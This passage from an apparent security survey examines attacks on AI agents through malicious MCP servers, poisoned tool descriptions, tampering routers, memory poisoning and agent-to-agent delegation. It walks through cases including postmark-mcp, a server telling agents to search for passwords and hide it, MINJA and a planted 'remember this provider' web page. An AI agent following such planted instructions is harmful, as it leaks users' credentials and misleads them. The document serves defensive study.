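Many tools return the whole record in all four cases because that is simpler to build. Zhang and colleagues at Arizona State found that when a tool's attack scenario proved unworkable on inspection, the reason was usually that the tool returned little data, not that it deliberately filtered its replies. Returning fewer fields is therefore a proven way to close an attack path, but it doesn't help with the last task in the table, which is the kind of work people buy coding agents to do.

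A fixed format helps with the middle cases. A form that offers "billing", "bug" or "other" gives an attacker nowhere to write an instruction. If the sender needs to write free text, a separate model with no tools can pick the category, as in Zychlinski's split agent. Supabase recommends a design of this type, called CaMeL, to developers who run their own models. The attacker can still make that model pick the wrong category, which may send the ticket to the wrong team but won't leak a table of tokens.

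A fixed format doesn't protect an agent when outsiders can choose the contents of a field that looks fixed. Sentry, for example, accepted permission-like tags from a stranger, although tags in an error report look like short labels from the owner's own program. A tool could pass on only the tag names that the owner has registered, with values of the expected type. But an agent repairing a fault would still need the error message, which the sender also controls.

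The remaining option is to keep outsiders' text apart from insiders'. Reddy and Gujral propose marking external e-mail in the prompt and never mixing it with internal documents. Ravia proposes a stricter rule, under which an e-mail from outside the company can't make the model use data from inside it. Marking is easy to add, but Ye and colleagues found that such labels have little effect on models, and Supabase's warnings only partly worked. The separation is stronger if software enforces it, for instance by having an agent read outsiders' tickets in a session that has no access to private tables. Microsoft has reportedly added an option that keeps outside mail out of Copilot's answers in some contexts, though those answers may then miss something a customer wrote.

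Software can separate text by author only if the record identifies who wrote it. The Jira ticket in Zenity's attack came from a connected help desk, and Lee's comment quoted a customer, so a rule that checks the account name would have let both through. An import program should keep the original sender's address with the text, and tools should attribute quoted passages to their original authors. Malicious insiders would still get past the rule.

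None of this separates a seller from its own product listing, because the seller writes all of it. The fixed format still helps. The study's public records already listed each product's features, limits and cost, so an assistant that compared products on those fields alone would have had no instructions to follow. The assistant could then show the user the seller's free text, labeled with the seller's name.

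## Malicious, impersonated and compromised tools

Someone who controls a tool chooses every field of every reply, including the IDs, dates and status codes that look like the service's own, whereas a seller who writes one product listing controls only that listing. The person controlling the tool can return correct results to one user and false ones to the next, or have the tool work normally until a certain day. A fixed output format keeps strangers from hiding instructions in a minor field, but it doesn't stop that person from putting a false value in a permitted field.

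A tool can also do harm that never shows in its replies, and how much harm it can do depends on where it runs. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, describes local and remote servers. A local server is a package that the host starts on the user's own computer, where it runs under the user's identity and can open the user's files. A remote server runs on a machine its publisher controls, and the agent reaches it over the web. It receives only what the agent sends, but outsiders can't see what it does with that data.

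*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 harmful things an installed tool could do, including sending the agent's memory or passwords to another computer, encrypting files and using up processor time. A tool normally sees the user's request and the agent's earlier steps only if the agent passes them on, but it can read the files where many agents store memory and login details. The list doesn't include returning a false answer. The nearest entry is adding false records to the agent's memory, which the model may read in a later task. The list isn't meant to be complete, but it fits the known cases, in which attackers have mostly used their tools to steal.

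### Descriptions reach the model before any call

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, explains that an MCP host has to show the model every tool's description so that the model can choose one. The descriptions are free text, and the protocol doesn't check them.

| | Poisoned description | Poisoned result |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reads it | On connection, before any call | After a call to that tool |
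| Who can write it | The publisher, or someone who has taken over the tool | Also anyone whose text the tool fetches |
| How long it lasts | Every session in which the server is connected | The session that made the call |
| How often it should change | Rarely | With almost every call |

A poisoned description can influence an agent that never uses the tool. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a harmless-looking tool whose description later changed. The new text led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

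*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a real campaign that used the same idea. In August 2026 a GitHub account proposed changes to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Most of the changes added a remote MCP server called productivity-suite, which offered to format and summarise text. The server counted the calls from each client. After the third call, it sent new descriptions and prompts telling the agent to look for passwords and login keys and to hide the search from the user. The replies to the calls stayed harmless, so a reviewer who tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong. No project had merged the changes when Fogel's team at Pillar Security checked, and the team reports no victims.

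Fogel recommends that the host store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask again if the definition changes. This should work well, because an honest tool rarely changes its description. The check doesn't work for results, which are supposed to change, and users can't yet count on it for descriptions. Island's *Your AI can be given secret instructions in plain English* cites a March 2026 study of seven major MCP clients that found significant weaknesses in how most of them handle poisoned descriptions. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) adds that hosts don't verify what the model writes before acting on it, so if a poisoned description persuades the model to do something, the host usually carries it out.

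### Six routes to a bad tool

| Route | What the attacker needs | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | An account where people publish tools | People who install the tool |
| Look-alike name | A name that people or models mistake for another | People who wanted the real tool |
| Rug pull | A tool that works, and some users | Users who receive the update |
| Stolen publisher account | An honest publisher's login or publishing key | That publisher's users |
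| Poisoned dependency | Control of a library that the tool uses | Users of every tool that relies on it |
| Break-in at a remote server | A flaw in the server, or its lapsed domain | Everyone connected to it |

Malicious tools are easy to publish and cheap to write. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), written by a researcher at the security company Ox Security, reports that MCP marketplaces have no equivalent of the automated malware scan that Google ran on Android apps in 2012. Hu and colleagues had coding models produce working malicious tools for 1.3 to 3.3 cents each, even though the models' makers had trained them to refuse harmful requests.

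Agents now choose packages too, so a look-alike name no longer has to fool a person. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces react-codeshift, a package name that had spread to 237 code repositories in copied agent skills before the package existed. After a researcher registered the name, the package got one to four downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the skills. An attacker who had registered it first could have run code on those agents' machines.

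Agents also install old tools from memory. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes an agent that passed over GitHub's own MCP server for an abandoned one it knew from training. Researchers at Glow Labs found that the agent had apparently supplied the old name itself in 98% of the sessions they studied. But they studied only sessions in which an abandoned server came up, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. The abandoned servers aren't malicious, but one has an unpatched flaw that lets a planted instruction run any command on the user's computer. Search results can also lead an agent to install a fake tool, as in the OpenClaw tests.

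An attacker who steals a publisher's account also gains the publisher's name and users. *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, by Endor Labs, describes a hijacked release of a code-generating package. The release ran on installation, collected cloud login details and published infected copies of itself in three public package registries. The package wasn't an agent tool, but MCP servers and skills come through the same registries, as *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out. In June 2026 a similar worm hit MCP-themed packages and tried to steal the keys of AI coding assistants.

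### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail, and its MCP server is available on GitHub. In September 2025 a developer published a copy of that server on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Postmark states that it had never put its server on npm and had nothing to do with the package. The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, found that fifteen earlier versions had worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field, so the developer received a copy of every e-mail an agent sent through the tool.

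The case combines a look-alike name with a rug pull. Koi presents it as an example of trust built up over months, but The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The developer had released fifteen clean versions in two days, so a version number like 1.0.15, which suggests a long record of maintenance to someone choosing a package, was misleading.

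Sources also differ on the number of downloads. Koi reports 1,500 a week, and The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both may be right if the weekly figure describes about one week rather than a steady rate. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public malware record for the package, dates from 26 September, eleven days after the first upload.

Koi guessed that 20% of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen e-mails a day. The number of real users may have been small, though, because many of the downloads may have been automatic. According to Aikido, programs that copy or scan everything on npm typically download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day. If they did the same for each of the 16 versions, they would account for 960 to 1,600 of the 1,643 total downloads. Nobody has shown that they did. None of these accounts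 names a victim.

The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. Copies people had already installed stayed on their computers and could keep forwarding mail. The agent had no way to notice the forwarding, because the tool did send the message it requested, and a reply reporting success would have been true.

### Has anyone falsified results in a real attack?

postmark-mcp stole data and didn't need to falsify anything it returned. The Deadbugz server changed its descriptions and prompts, also in order to steal, and left its results alone. No real attack described here involved a tool that fed an agent false data on its owner's orders.

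Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes how an attacker who already controls a user's computer could present Claude Desktop with browser tabs that don't exist. ContextCrush, an attack on the coding tool Cursor, is closer to ordinary use. The agent fetched documentation from a poisoned library on the Context7 service, and hidden instructions told it to copy local files into a GitHub issue. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) presents this as a real incident but mentions no victim. The poisoned documentation also contained instructions rather than false facts.

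Falsified results may be rare because theft is easier. An attacker whose code runs on the user's computer can take passwords directly, without having to influence the model. A false answer helps the attacker only if they can predict what the agent will do with it, such as buying a particular product.

Attacks that alter tool results may also be common and go unnoticed. Koi found the extra line that copied e-mails by reading the code, and a victim could find the copies in a log, but a wrong price or a missing search hit looks like an ordinary mistake. In Tao and Yin's laboratory tests, altered results cut agents' success rate by about a third without producing an error message. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence about published packages, whose code security companies scan all the time, but weak evidence about remote servers, whose code outsiders cannot read.

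### What Ox Security's percentages are percentages of

For its report *Plug and Pray*, Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, the Python package index PyPI, and collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports the main figures, but none of the percentages are out of all 542,207 components.

| Finding | Figure | Share of what |
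|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in MCP servers | 22% | MCP servers that Ox flagged |
| Code that runs on install or import, in MCP servers | 16% | MCP servers that Ox flagged |
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning in skills | 26% | Apparently the flagged skills |
| Code that runs on install or import, in skills | 0% | Apparently the flagged skills |
| Instructions to send data out, in skills | 44% | Apparently the flagged skills |
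| Ox could find a source owner | 70% | MCP servers, perhaps only flagged ones |
| Server runs on the publisher's infrastructure | 67% | MCP servers, perhaps only flagged ones |
| Malicious in the first version Ox saw | 82% | Presumably only malicious MCP servers |

The 22% is therefore not the share of all MCP servers that carry planted instructions, and the article doesn't give the number of flagged servers needed to work out that share. The 82% can hardly refer to all MCP servers, because that would make most of them malicious.

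If 82% of the malicious servers were already malicious when Ox first saw them, at most 18% became malicious while Ox was watching. Koi caught postmark-mcp by noticing a change between versions, a method that would have caught at most those 18%. The rest had no clean version to compare with, so checking a server before first installing it matters more.

Rug pulls could still be more important than the 18% suggests. Ox began its scan in July 2026, so a server that turned malicious in June counts towards the 82%. The 18% is also a share of servers, not victims. A tool that is malicious from its first day has to find users, while a rug pull or a stolen account starts with the users the tool already has.

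### Malicious skills on ClawHub and elsewhere

A skill can be harmful without containing any code, because the agent follows its written instructions. ClawHub is a public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* reports that in February 2026 the security team Antiy CERT described a coordinated campaign that had poisoned 1,184 skills there.

That same month, the security company Snyk (2026) announced that it had found prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. According to Obot, Snyk had scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 of them (1.9%) as malicious. Obot calls the 36% a "flaw rate". The 36% and the 1,467 probably describe the same skills, since 1,467 is 36.8% of 3,984.

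A larger study of 98,380 skills from two other marketplaces found a much lower rate, with 157 confirmed as malicious, or 0.16%, according to a summary by hackernoobtips. The studies may also have defined "malicious" differently, so neither rate applies to skills in general.

In August 2026, Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal login details, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, although downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims. Noma Security, in an analysis reported by Help Net Security, argued that skills resist such rug pulls because they are usually static files that the user has to update by hand, but this protects only people whose software doesn't fetch a newer copy.

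### Break-ins at remote servers

Padilla searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. He confirmed 640 as live, tested 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of the 414, 91.8% had no OAuth, a common standard for controlling who may use a service. Across the 640 servers, each of which can offer several tools, he counted 687 tools that would run operating-system commands with no access control.

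An open server isn't necessarily unsafe, since a public weather lookup doesn't need a login. The 414 are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the more than 21,000 servers that an internet scan had detected. But an intruder who can run commands on a server could change what it returns to every user, and the replies would still come from the right address. Some of the flaws were in prompt templates, which a server supplies and the host passes to the model word for word. An outsider could use these flaws to override the model's instructions without taking over the server. Padilla looked only for weaknesses, so the study doesn't show whether anyone has carried out either attack.

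Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. But many of the missing servers may have been short-lived experiments. Nine of them had critical flaws, so some owners may have taken them down to fix a problem.

In 2026, Ox Security ran its own commands on six live services with paying customers, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. The services used MCP software that starts a local server by running whatever command it receives, and the command ran even when no server started. Anthropic told Ox that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change, and it later advised developers to use such connections with caution. The approval argument makes sense for people setting up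 their own computers, but it is less convincing when a customer types the command and it runs on the company's computer.

An attacker may be able to take over a tool's server without breaking in, by registering its expired domain. Ox's study of public listings reduced 15,465 servers to 5,095 distinct hostnames, six of which were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server and could answer them with anything.

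### Review and scanning

Security scanners disagree widely about how risky MCP servers are. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a signal the study found unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% in its lowest risk band. Island, a browser company, scanned 33,563 server builds and reported at least one significant finding for 49%, but Mitchell (2026), in *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*, notes that these were not confirmed vulnerabilities.

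Hu and colleagues tested scanners on tools they knew to be malicious or harmless. They collected 10,573 real tools from three marketplaces, inserted a malicious function into 5,727 of them and kept the other 4,846 as harmless examples. They also generated 1,300 tools that each did only one harmful thing, 100 for each of the 13 behaviours. The scanners included VirusTotal, general code checkers such as Semgrep, and products from Cisco, Tencent and Ant Group designed for agent tools. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

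The test may have been harder than real life because Hu and colleagues rejected any generated tool that was too similar to earlier ones. Real attackers often reuse code, as the Deadbugz account did, but criminals could get the same variety by using a cheap coding model.

False alarms are a serious problem because malicious tools are rare. Suppose that 2% of tools are malicious, close to Snyk's figure for skills, and that a scanner catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of harmless tools. The chance that a flagged tool is really malicious is

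$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

In a study of 98,380 skills, automated scanning flagged 4,287, and further tests confirmed only 3.7% of those as malicious. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with most flagged tools might soon stop looking carefully.

A review also covers only what the reviewer sees at the time. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the security company AIR got a fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and says it reached 26,000 agents. The skill did no harm, so this is better evidence of how quickly an unknown publisher can find users than of how scanners handle malware.

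### Pinning and signing

Pinning means telling the software to use one exact version of a package, which should stop a rug pull. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) explains why it often doesn't. At the network security company Corelight, one pinned server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. The launcher fetched the right version of the server but ignored the project's lock file, which lists exact versions of the libraries the server depends on. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including its cryptography library. Corelight then reviewed 35 servers and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 of them could also fetch new code.

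The risk depends on how often the software rebuilds its set of libraries. If an attacker's release of one library stays up for a time $L$ before someone removes it, and the rebuilds are a longer time $T$ apart, the chance of picking it up is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{L}{T}$$

Corelight's server was rebuilt about every two days, so a bad release that stayed up for four hours would have had about an 8% chance of ending up in a build. The assistant started the server 162 times that week, nearly once an hour on average. If the server had fetched fresh libraries at every start, as servers set to "latest" do with their own code, it would almost certainly have picked up the bad release.

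Corelight froze five servers by installing them once from complete lock files and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started them 457 times, and the packages never changed. However, frozen code misses security fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages already had newer versions. Someone has to review and update the lock files, and the next update may include the attacker's release.

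Pinning also works only if the agent enforces it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin even though the agent had recorded a hash of the approved version. No marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update the agent.

A package with a valid signature can still be harmful. The hijacked release that Endor Labs found had valid npm provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built. Signatures also help little when the user doesn't recognise the signer. In Island's study, 92% of the packages with an identifiable owner had no match to a GitHub-verified organisation. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* claims that agent tools have none of npm's protections, such as signing and mandatory two-step login for major publishers. That is fair for remote MCP servers but too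 strong for the many that people install from npm.

| Check | Package on the user's computer | Server on the publisher's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Shows what will run, if the reader is careful | Shows only what the publisher chose to release |
| Pinning | Works if it covers every dependency | Fixes the address but not the code behind it |
| Signing | Identifies the publisher of this exact code | Can identify the server but not its current code |
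| Fingerprinting descriptions | Detects a changed description | Detects a changed description |
| Restricting file access | Limits what the tool can steal directly | Adds little, since the tool can't open local files itself |

For remote servers, most of these checks don't cover the code that actually runs. The publisher can release clean code on GitHub, run different code on the server and change it between two calls, with no update for anyone to inspect. Ox's researcher makes this point about code review, and it applies equally to pinning and signing. A user can still limit what the agent sends to such a server and require approval before the agent reads passwords or sends mail because of something the server returned.

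A company that needs stronger protection can run a remote tool's server itself, from a frozen copy of the code that it can inspect. This works only if the publisher releases the code, and many servers in the official MCP registry come without it.

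## Results altered or passed on between the tool and the model

Even when a tool returns the correct result, that result can be changed before the model reads it. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that manages or resells access to language models, and whoever runs the router can alter tool results. An agent can also pass on poisoned text in a form that no longer looks like a stranger wrote it. For example, it may copy a claim from a web page into its memory and read it back weeks later, or give a stranger's instruction to another agent as a task.

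### Where the encrypted connection ends

TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser, protects data as it travels between two computers. To use a router, a developer enters its address in the agent's settings in place of the model provider's. The agent then opens an encrypted connection to the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a provider and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way. An eavesdropper can't read either connection, but the router has the full text of the request and reply because both connections end there.

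Developers use routers to reach many models through one account, often at a lower price, and because some providers are hard to buy from directly in their region. A request can pass through more intermediaries than the developer knows about. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The reseller uses an aggregator, which uses the router OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company hosting the model. All four handle the text unencrypted, though the developer chose only the reseller.

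An agent's requests normally repeat the whole context, so a router sees every tool result, usually many times. Let $H_t$ be the context that the agent sends at step $t$ and $r_t$ the reply of the model $\pi$. The router can apply a change $\rho$ in either direction:

$$\tilde H_t = \rho_{\text{out}}(H_t), \qquad r_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde H_t), \qquad \tilde r_t = \rho_{\text{back}}(r_t)$$

A router could change a weather tool's correct reading of 72°F to 27°F in the context it forwards to the model. The user's own log would still show 72°F, because the change happens after the text leaves the user's computer. A router could instead change the model's reply, replacing whatever the model decided without needing to mislead it.

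### What nine routers changed

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026). They bought access to 28 from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. In a sandbox, they connected a coding agent to each router, ran every command that came back and watched the effects. One paid router and eight free ones replaced a tool call with a command or package of the attacker's choice.

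All nine routers made the change to the model's reply. This shows that some router operators alter traffic to attack their customers, but not that any of them altered a tool result on its way to the model. As with malicious tools, a more direct attack is easier, because a command placed in the reply doesn't depend on the model obeying it. Altering a tool result would suit an attacker who wants the model to give a false answer or to explain the harmful step in its own words.

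There is also some evidence from outgoing traffic. The researchers let login details for Amazon's cloud service pass through the routers, and someone later used the details sent through 17 free routers. Another free router's operator, or someone with access to it, emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted. So people read the traffic that carries tool results, even if nobody has caught them rewriting it.

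The count of nine is a minimum. One router made no changes until it had handled 50 requests, and another attacked only sessions that approved commands automatically and worked on projects written in Rust or Go. A tester who sent either one a few requests would probably have found nothing wrong. The sample also came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and left out the services that large companies use, so 2% isn't the share of malicious routers in general.

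A later test found no such attacks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, sent harmless coding and set-up requests to 20 routers and confirmed no planted content in 3,332 responses. That doesn't contradict the April study. If 9 in 428 routers were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 65% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{9}{428}\right)^{20} \approx 0.65$$

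The 20 routers weren't a random sample either, because the researchers chose services with an English interface that accept cards or PayPal. The researchers also sent only single questions, which would not trigger an attack that waits for a long session with tools. Four of the routers returned tool calls after the researchers switched tools off, but none did when the researchers repeated the test.

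Wu and colleagues also found that five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The routers may have added their own text to the prompt or overstated the bill, but the researchers could not tell which.

Attackers can also compromise a router whose operator is honest. In March 2026 they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a router program that companies run for themselves. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the added code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Liu and colleagues also set up weakly protected relays as bait, and strangers added them to working supply chains. The relays carried 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which ran with automatic approval. The users had no way to see that their traffic passed through a stranger's computer.

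### What a changed reply does to a coding agent

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, measured what happens after a reply is altered, which the April study did not cover. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls that ran malicious code, inserted bugs, leaked private data or added bad packages. Their own router inserted one of these calls into recorded work on real software problems. They tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with 1,200 runs for each setting.

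None of the four agents blocked a single call in any of the built-in modes tested. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but that restriction is an instruction to the model, and the harmful call didn't come from the model. The modes with automatic review also failed, because the review request went through the same router. The researchers didn't test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves steps, so the result doesn't show what a careful user would catch. That user would have few other signs of the attack, since the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

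Adding a list of permitted web domains and packages stopped 31–44% of the harmful calls. A separate model that reviewed each call over a direct connection stopped 39–64%. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a similar list blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. The difference probably comes from the test cases. The attacks Liu and colleagues tested fetched something from an unknown domain or installed an unknown package, which such a list checks, while many of the calls written by Fu and colleagues edited files. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker who hosts the harmful file on a permitted domain gets past the list every time.

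Fu and colleagues changed only replies, so they didn't measure what a router could do by rewriting tool results. Tao and Yin altered tool results, so their experiment is a better guide to that. A list of permitted commands would not have helped in their experiment, because the agents did nothing suspicious and only gave wrong answers.

### Signed replies and sealed routers

Liu and colleagues propose that model providers sign their replies, much as mail services sign e-mail. The signature would cover the model's name, the tool, its arguments, the reason the model stopped and a one-time number from the user's software. The agent would check the signature before running anything. The researchers found no major provider that offers this.

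Signing the model's responses would deal with the nine routers, but it would not protect tool results. If a router changes 72°F to 27°F in the outgoing context, the model recommends a coat based on the false reading, and the provider signs that advice. The signature would also have to cover the request, for example through a fingerprint of the text the provider received, which the agent could compare with what it sent. Legitimate routers would often fail that check, because some convert requests from one provider's format to another's.

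*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that uses an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. The user's encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where a program of 851 lines passes the text on without changing it. Before sending anything, the user's software checks a fingerprint of that program, certified by the hardware. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, where the operator can see how much a customer uses but not what the customer sends. In tests, all four kinds of attack from the April study worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS, which added a delay of about six milliseconds per request.

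| | Signed replies | Router in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Router changes the model's reply | The agent can detect it | The operator can't do it |
| Router changes a tool result | Not detected unless the signature covers the request | The operator can't do it |
| Router copies passwords from the traffic | No protection | The operator can't read them |
| Text was already poisoned when the tool returned it | No protection | No protection |
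| Who has to act | Every model provider | The router's operator, and users who insist on it |

AEGIS users have to trust the hardware maker and the model provider, and the design doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets by measuring the processor. The operator still learns the length and timing of each message. The fingerprint proves which program is running, but someone has to read that program to know that it can be trusted. The researchers used two coding agents as auditors, and one found eight of the ten planted faults while the other found all ten.

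A dishonest router operator has no reason to install these protections, so they help only customers who refuse to use routers without them. Most developers would gain more from connecting directly to the provider when they can.

### A web page that becomes a memory

Many assistants now keep a memory between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), it can include a user's preferences, details of past projects and standing instructions, such as always to reply formally. The assistant searches this memory when a new task seems related and adds what it finds to the context, so a saved memory works like a tool result from the assistant's own records.

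Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, a post for the security company Forcepoint, shows how an outsider's text could get in, using a company's travel assistant as the example:

1. The attacker publishes a page designed to rank for searches about emergency travel booking.
2. The assistant opens the page while looking something up. The page mentions heavy rain and possible delays, and hidden text near the end is addressed to AI.
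3. The assistant's browser tool turns the page into plain text, which puts the hidden part next to the weather.
4. The hidden part names an invented company, ABC Travel Support, as the official provider for emergency bookings. It gives a web address and asks the assistant to remember this for future travel tasks.
5. The assistant saves it as a fact.
6. A month later the user's flight is cancelled. The user asks what to do, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

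By step 6 the page may be gone, and the user's question has nothing to do with the search that led there. Closing the session, which ends most other attacks through tool results, makes no difference. The attacker pays for this with extra steps that can fail:

$$P(\text{misled}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{saved} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{recalled})$$

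Faizan gives no figures for any of these. He calls his program a concept and not a full attack, and it contains no language model. It saves a memory when the page contains certain phrases, and Faizan wrote the page to contain them. The program makes the sequence easy to follow, but it can't show whether a real assistant would save the claim. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, other researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

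Faizan suggests that the assistant give each new memory a risk score before saving it. The score rises if the text asks the reader to remember something, introduces an unknown company, contradicts an older memory or concerns a sensitive subject such as payments. The assistant can then reject a risky memory or ask the user about it. The rule on contradictions looks the most useful, because if a company already had a travel portal on record, the assistant would ask before replacing it with ABC Travel Support.

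The scoring in the sample program is much cruder. A memory that the user hasn't confirmed gets 25 points, any mention of words such as "support" or "booking" adds 25, and 50 points is enough to block it. An airline's real support hours, read from its own website, would be blocked. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with their own scoring system in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. A threshold that was too strict rejected every memory, and one that was too loose let subtle attacks through.

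### MINJA and the doubts about it

An attacker may not need a web page if several people share an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who only asks questions. One of the attacked agents looks up patients' records for medical staff. It saves earlier questions with the reasoning that answered them, and when a new question arrives, it retrieves the most similar ones as examples to follow.

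The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a note saying that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this in its reasoning, and the system saves the question and the reasoning together. The attacker then asks again several times, shortening the note each time, until the saved question looks completely normal and only the reasoning contains the false link. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves this example, copies its reasoning and looks up B.

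Across three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the attacker got the false record into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the agent followed it 76.8% of the time. The attack depends on a memory that all users share. The researchers argue that shared memory is common, and that an attacker could take over someone's account where memory is not shared. Still, a personal assistant with a separate memory for each user is much less exposed.

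Sunil and colleagues suspected that the rates also depended on how few other records the memory held. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, starting with an empty memory, and it succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.9% with Llama 3.1 8B. When they first added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. With Llama, nearly all the poisoned records still entered the memory, but the model followed the correct examples beside them.

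The experiment was small, with one pair of patients, one question and two small models. The researchers describe using 50 versions of the attacker's note, but 50 trials can't give a success rate of 6.7%, so the real number of trials was probably different. Their agent also chose examples by counting how many characters differ between two questions, and an agent that searches by meaning might choose different ones. Still, the drop is large, and it makes sense that a false record works less well when the system also holds true ones. An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing a patient with no history in the system. Fake products in search results have the same advantage when no legitimate page mentions them.

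*MemVenom* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of up to 99.15% against web agents running on GPT-5-family models. The researchers put the poisoned entries in the agents' memory themselves, then showed the agents pages containing a special image that made them retrieve the entries. The figure is therefore a best case for only the last two factors in the formula. It leaves out the problem of getting the entries into memory, which is where the travel example begins.

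### Instructions passed from agent to agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, so that one reads documents, for example, and another runs commands. In an attack described in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the first agent reads a poisoned document containing instructions to do something in a terminal. It has no terminal access, so it passes the task to an agent that does. The second agent runs the harmful command and sends back the result.

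The second agent never sees the document. It receives a request from another agent in the place where its instructions normally arrive, so a filter that checks its tool results for planted commands would find nothing. The attack also gets around the common precaution of giving no dangerous tools to the agent that reads strangers' text. That precaution works only if the agent can't send free-form requests to other agents.

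Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher writing as Syed, outlined a version of this in a June 2026 draft and calls it "protocol pivoting" (Syed (2026), *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*). An instruction in outside text makes an agent use an MCP tool on an internal company service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent through a different standard, such as Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, and the second agent trusts the first as a colleague. The second agent may then deal with an outside service in the first agent's name. In the draft, Syed gave no test results for the pattern and called it an area for further analysis.

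Reports of demonstrations followed in October. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes no independent confirmation here, but reports Mohiuddin's statement that those organisations and the software company Weaviate have all fixed the flaw he exploited. The French report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* adds the security company Rapid7 and the US federal government, and says that in every case an attacker could have made one agent pass harmful instructions to others. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) says this would be hard to notice because each agent may be doing exactly what it was designed to do, with the first receiving an instruction, the second treating it as a legitimate task and the third carrying out a permitted action.

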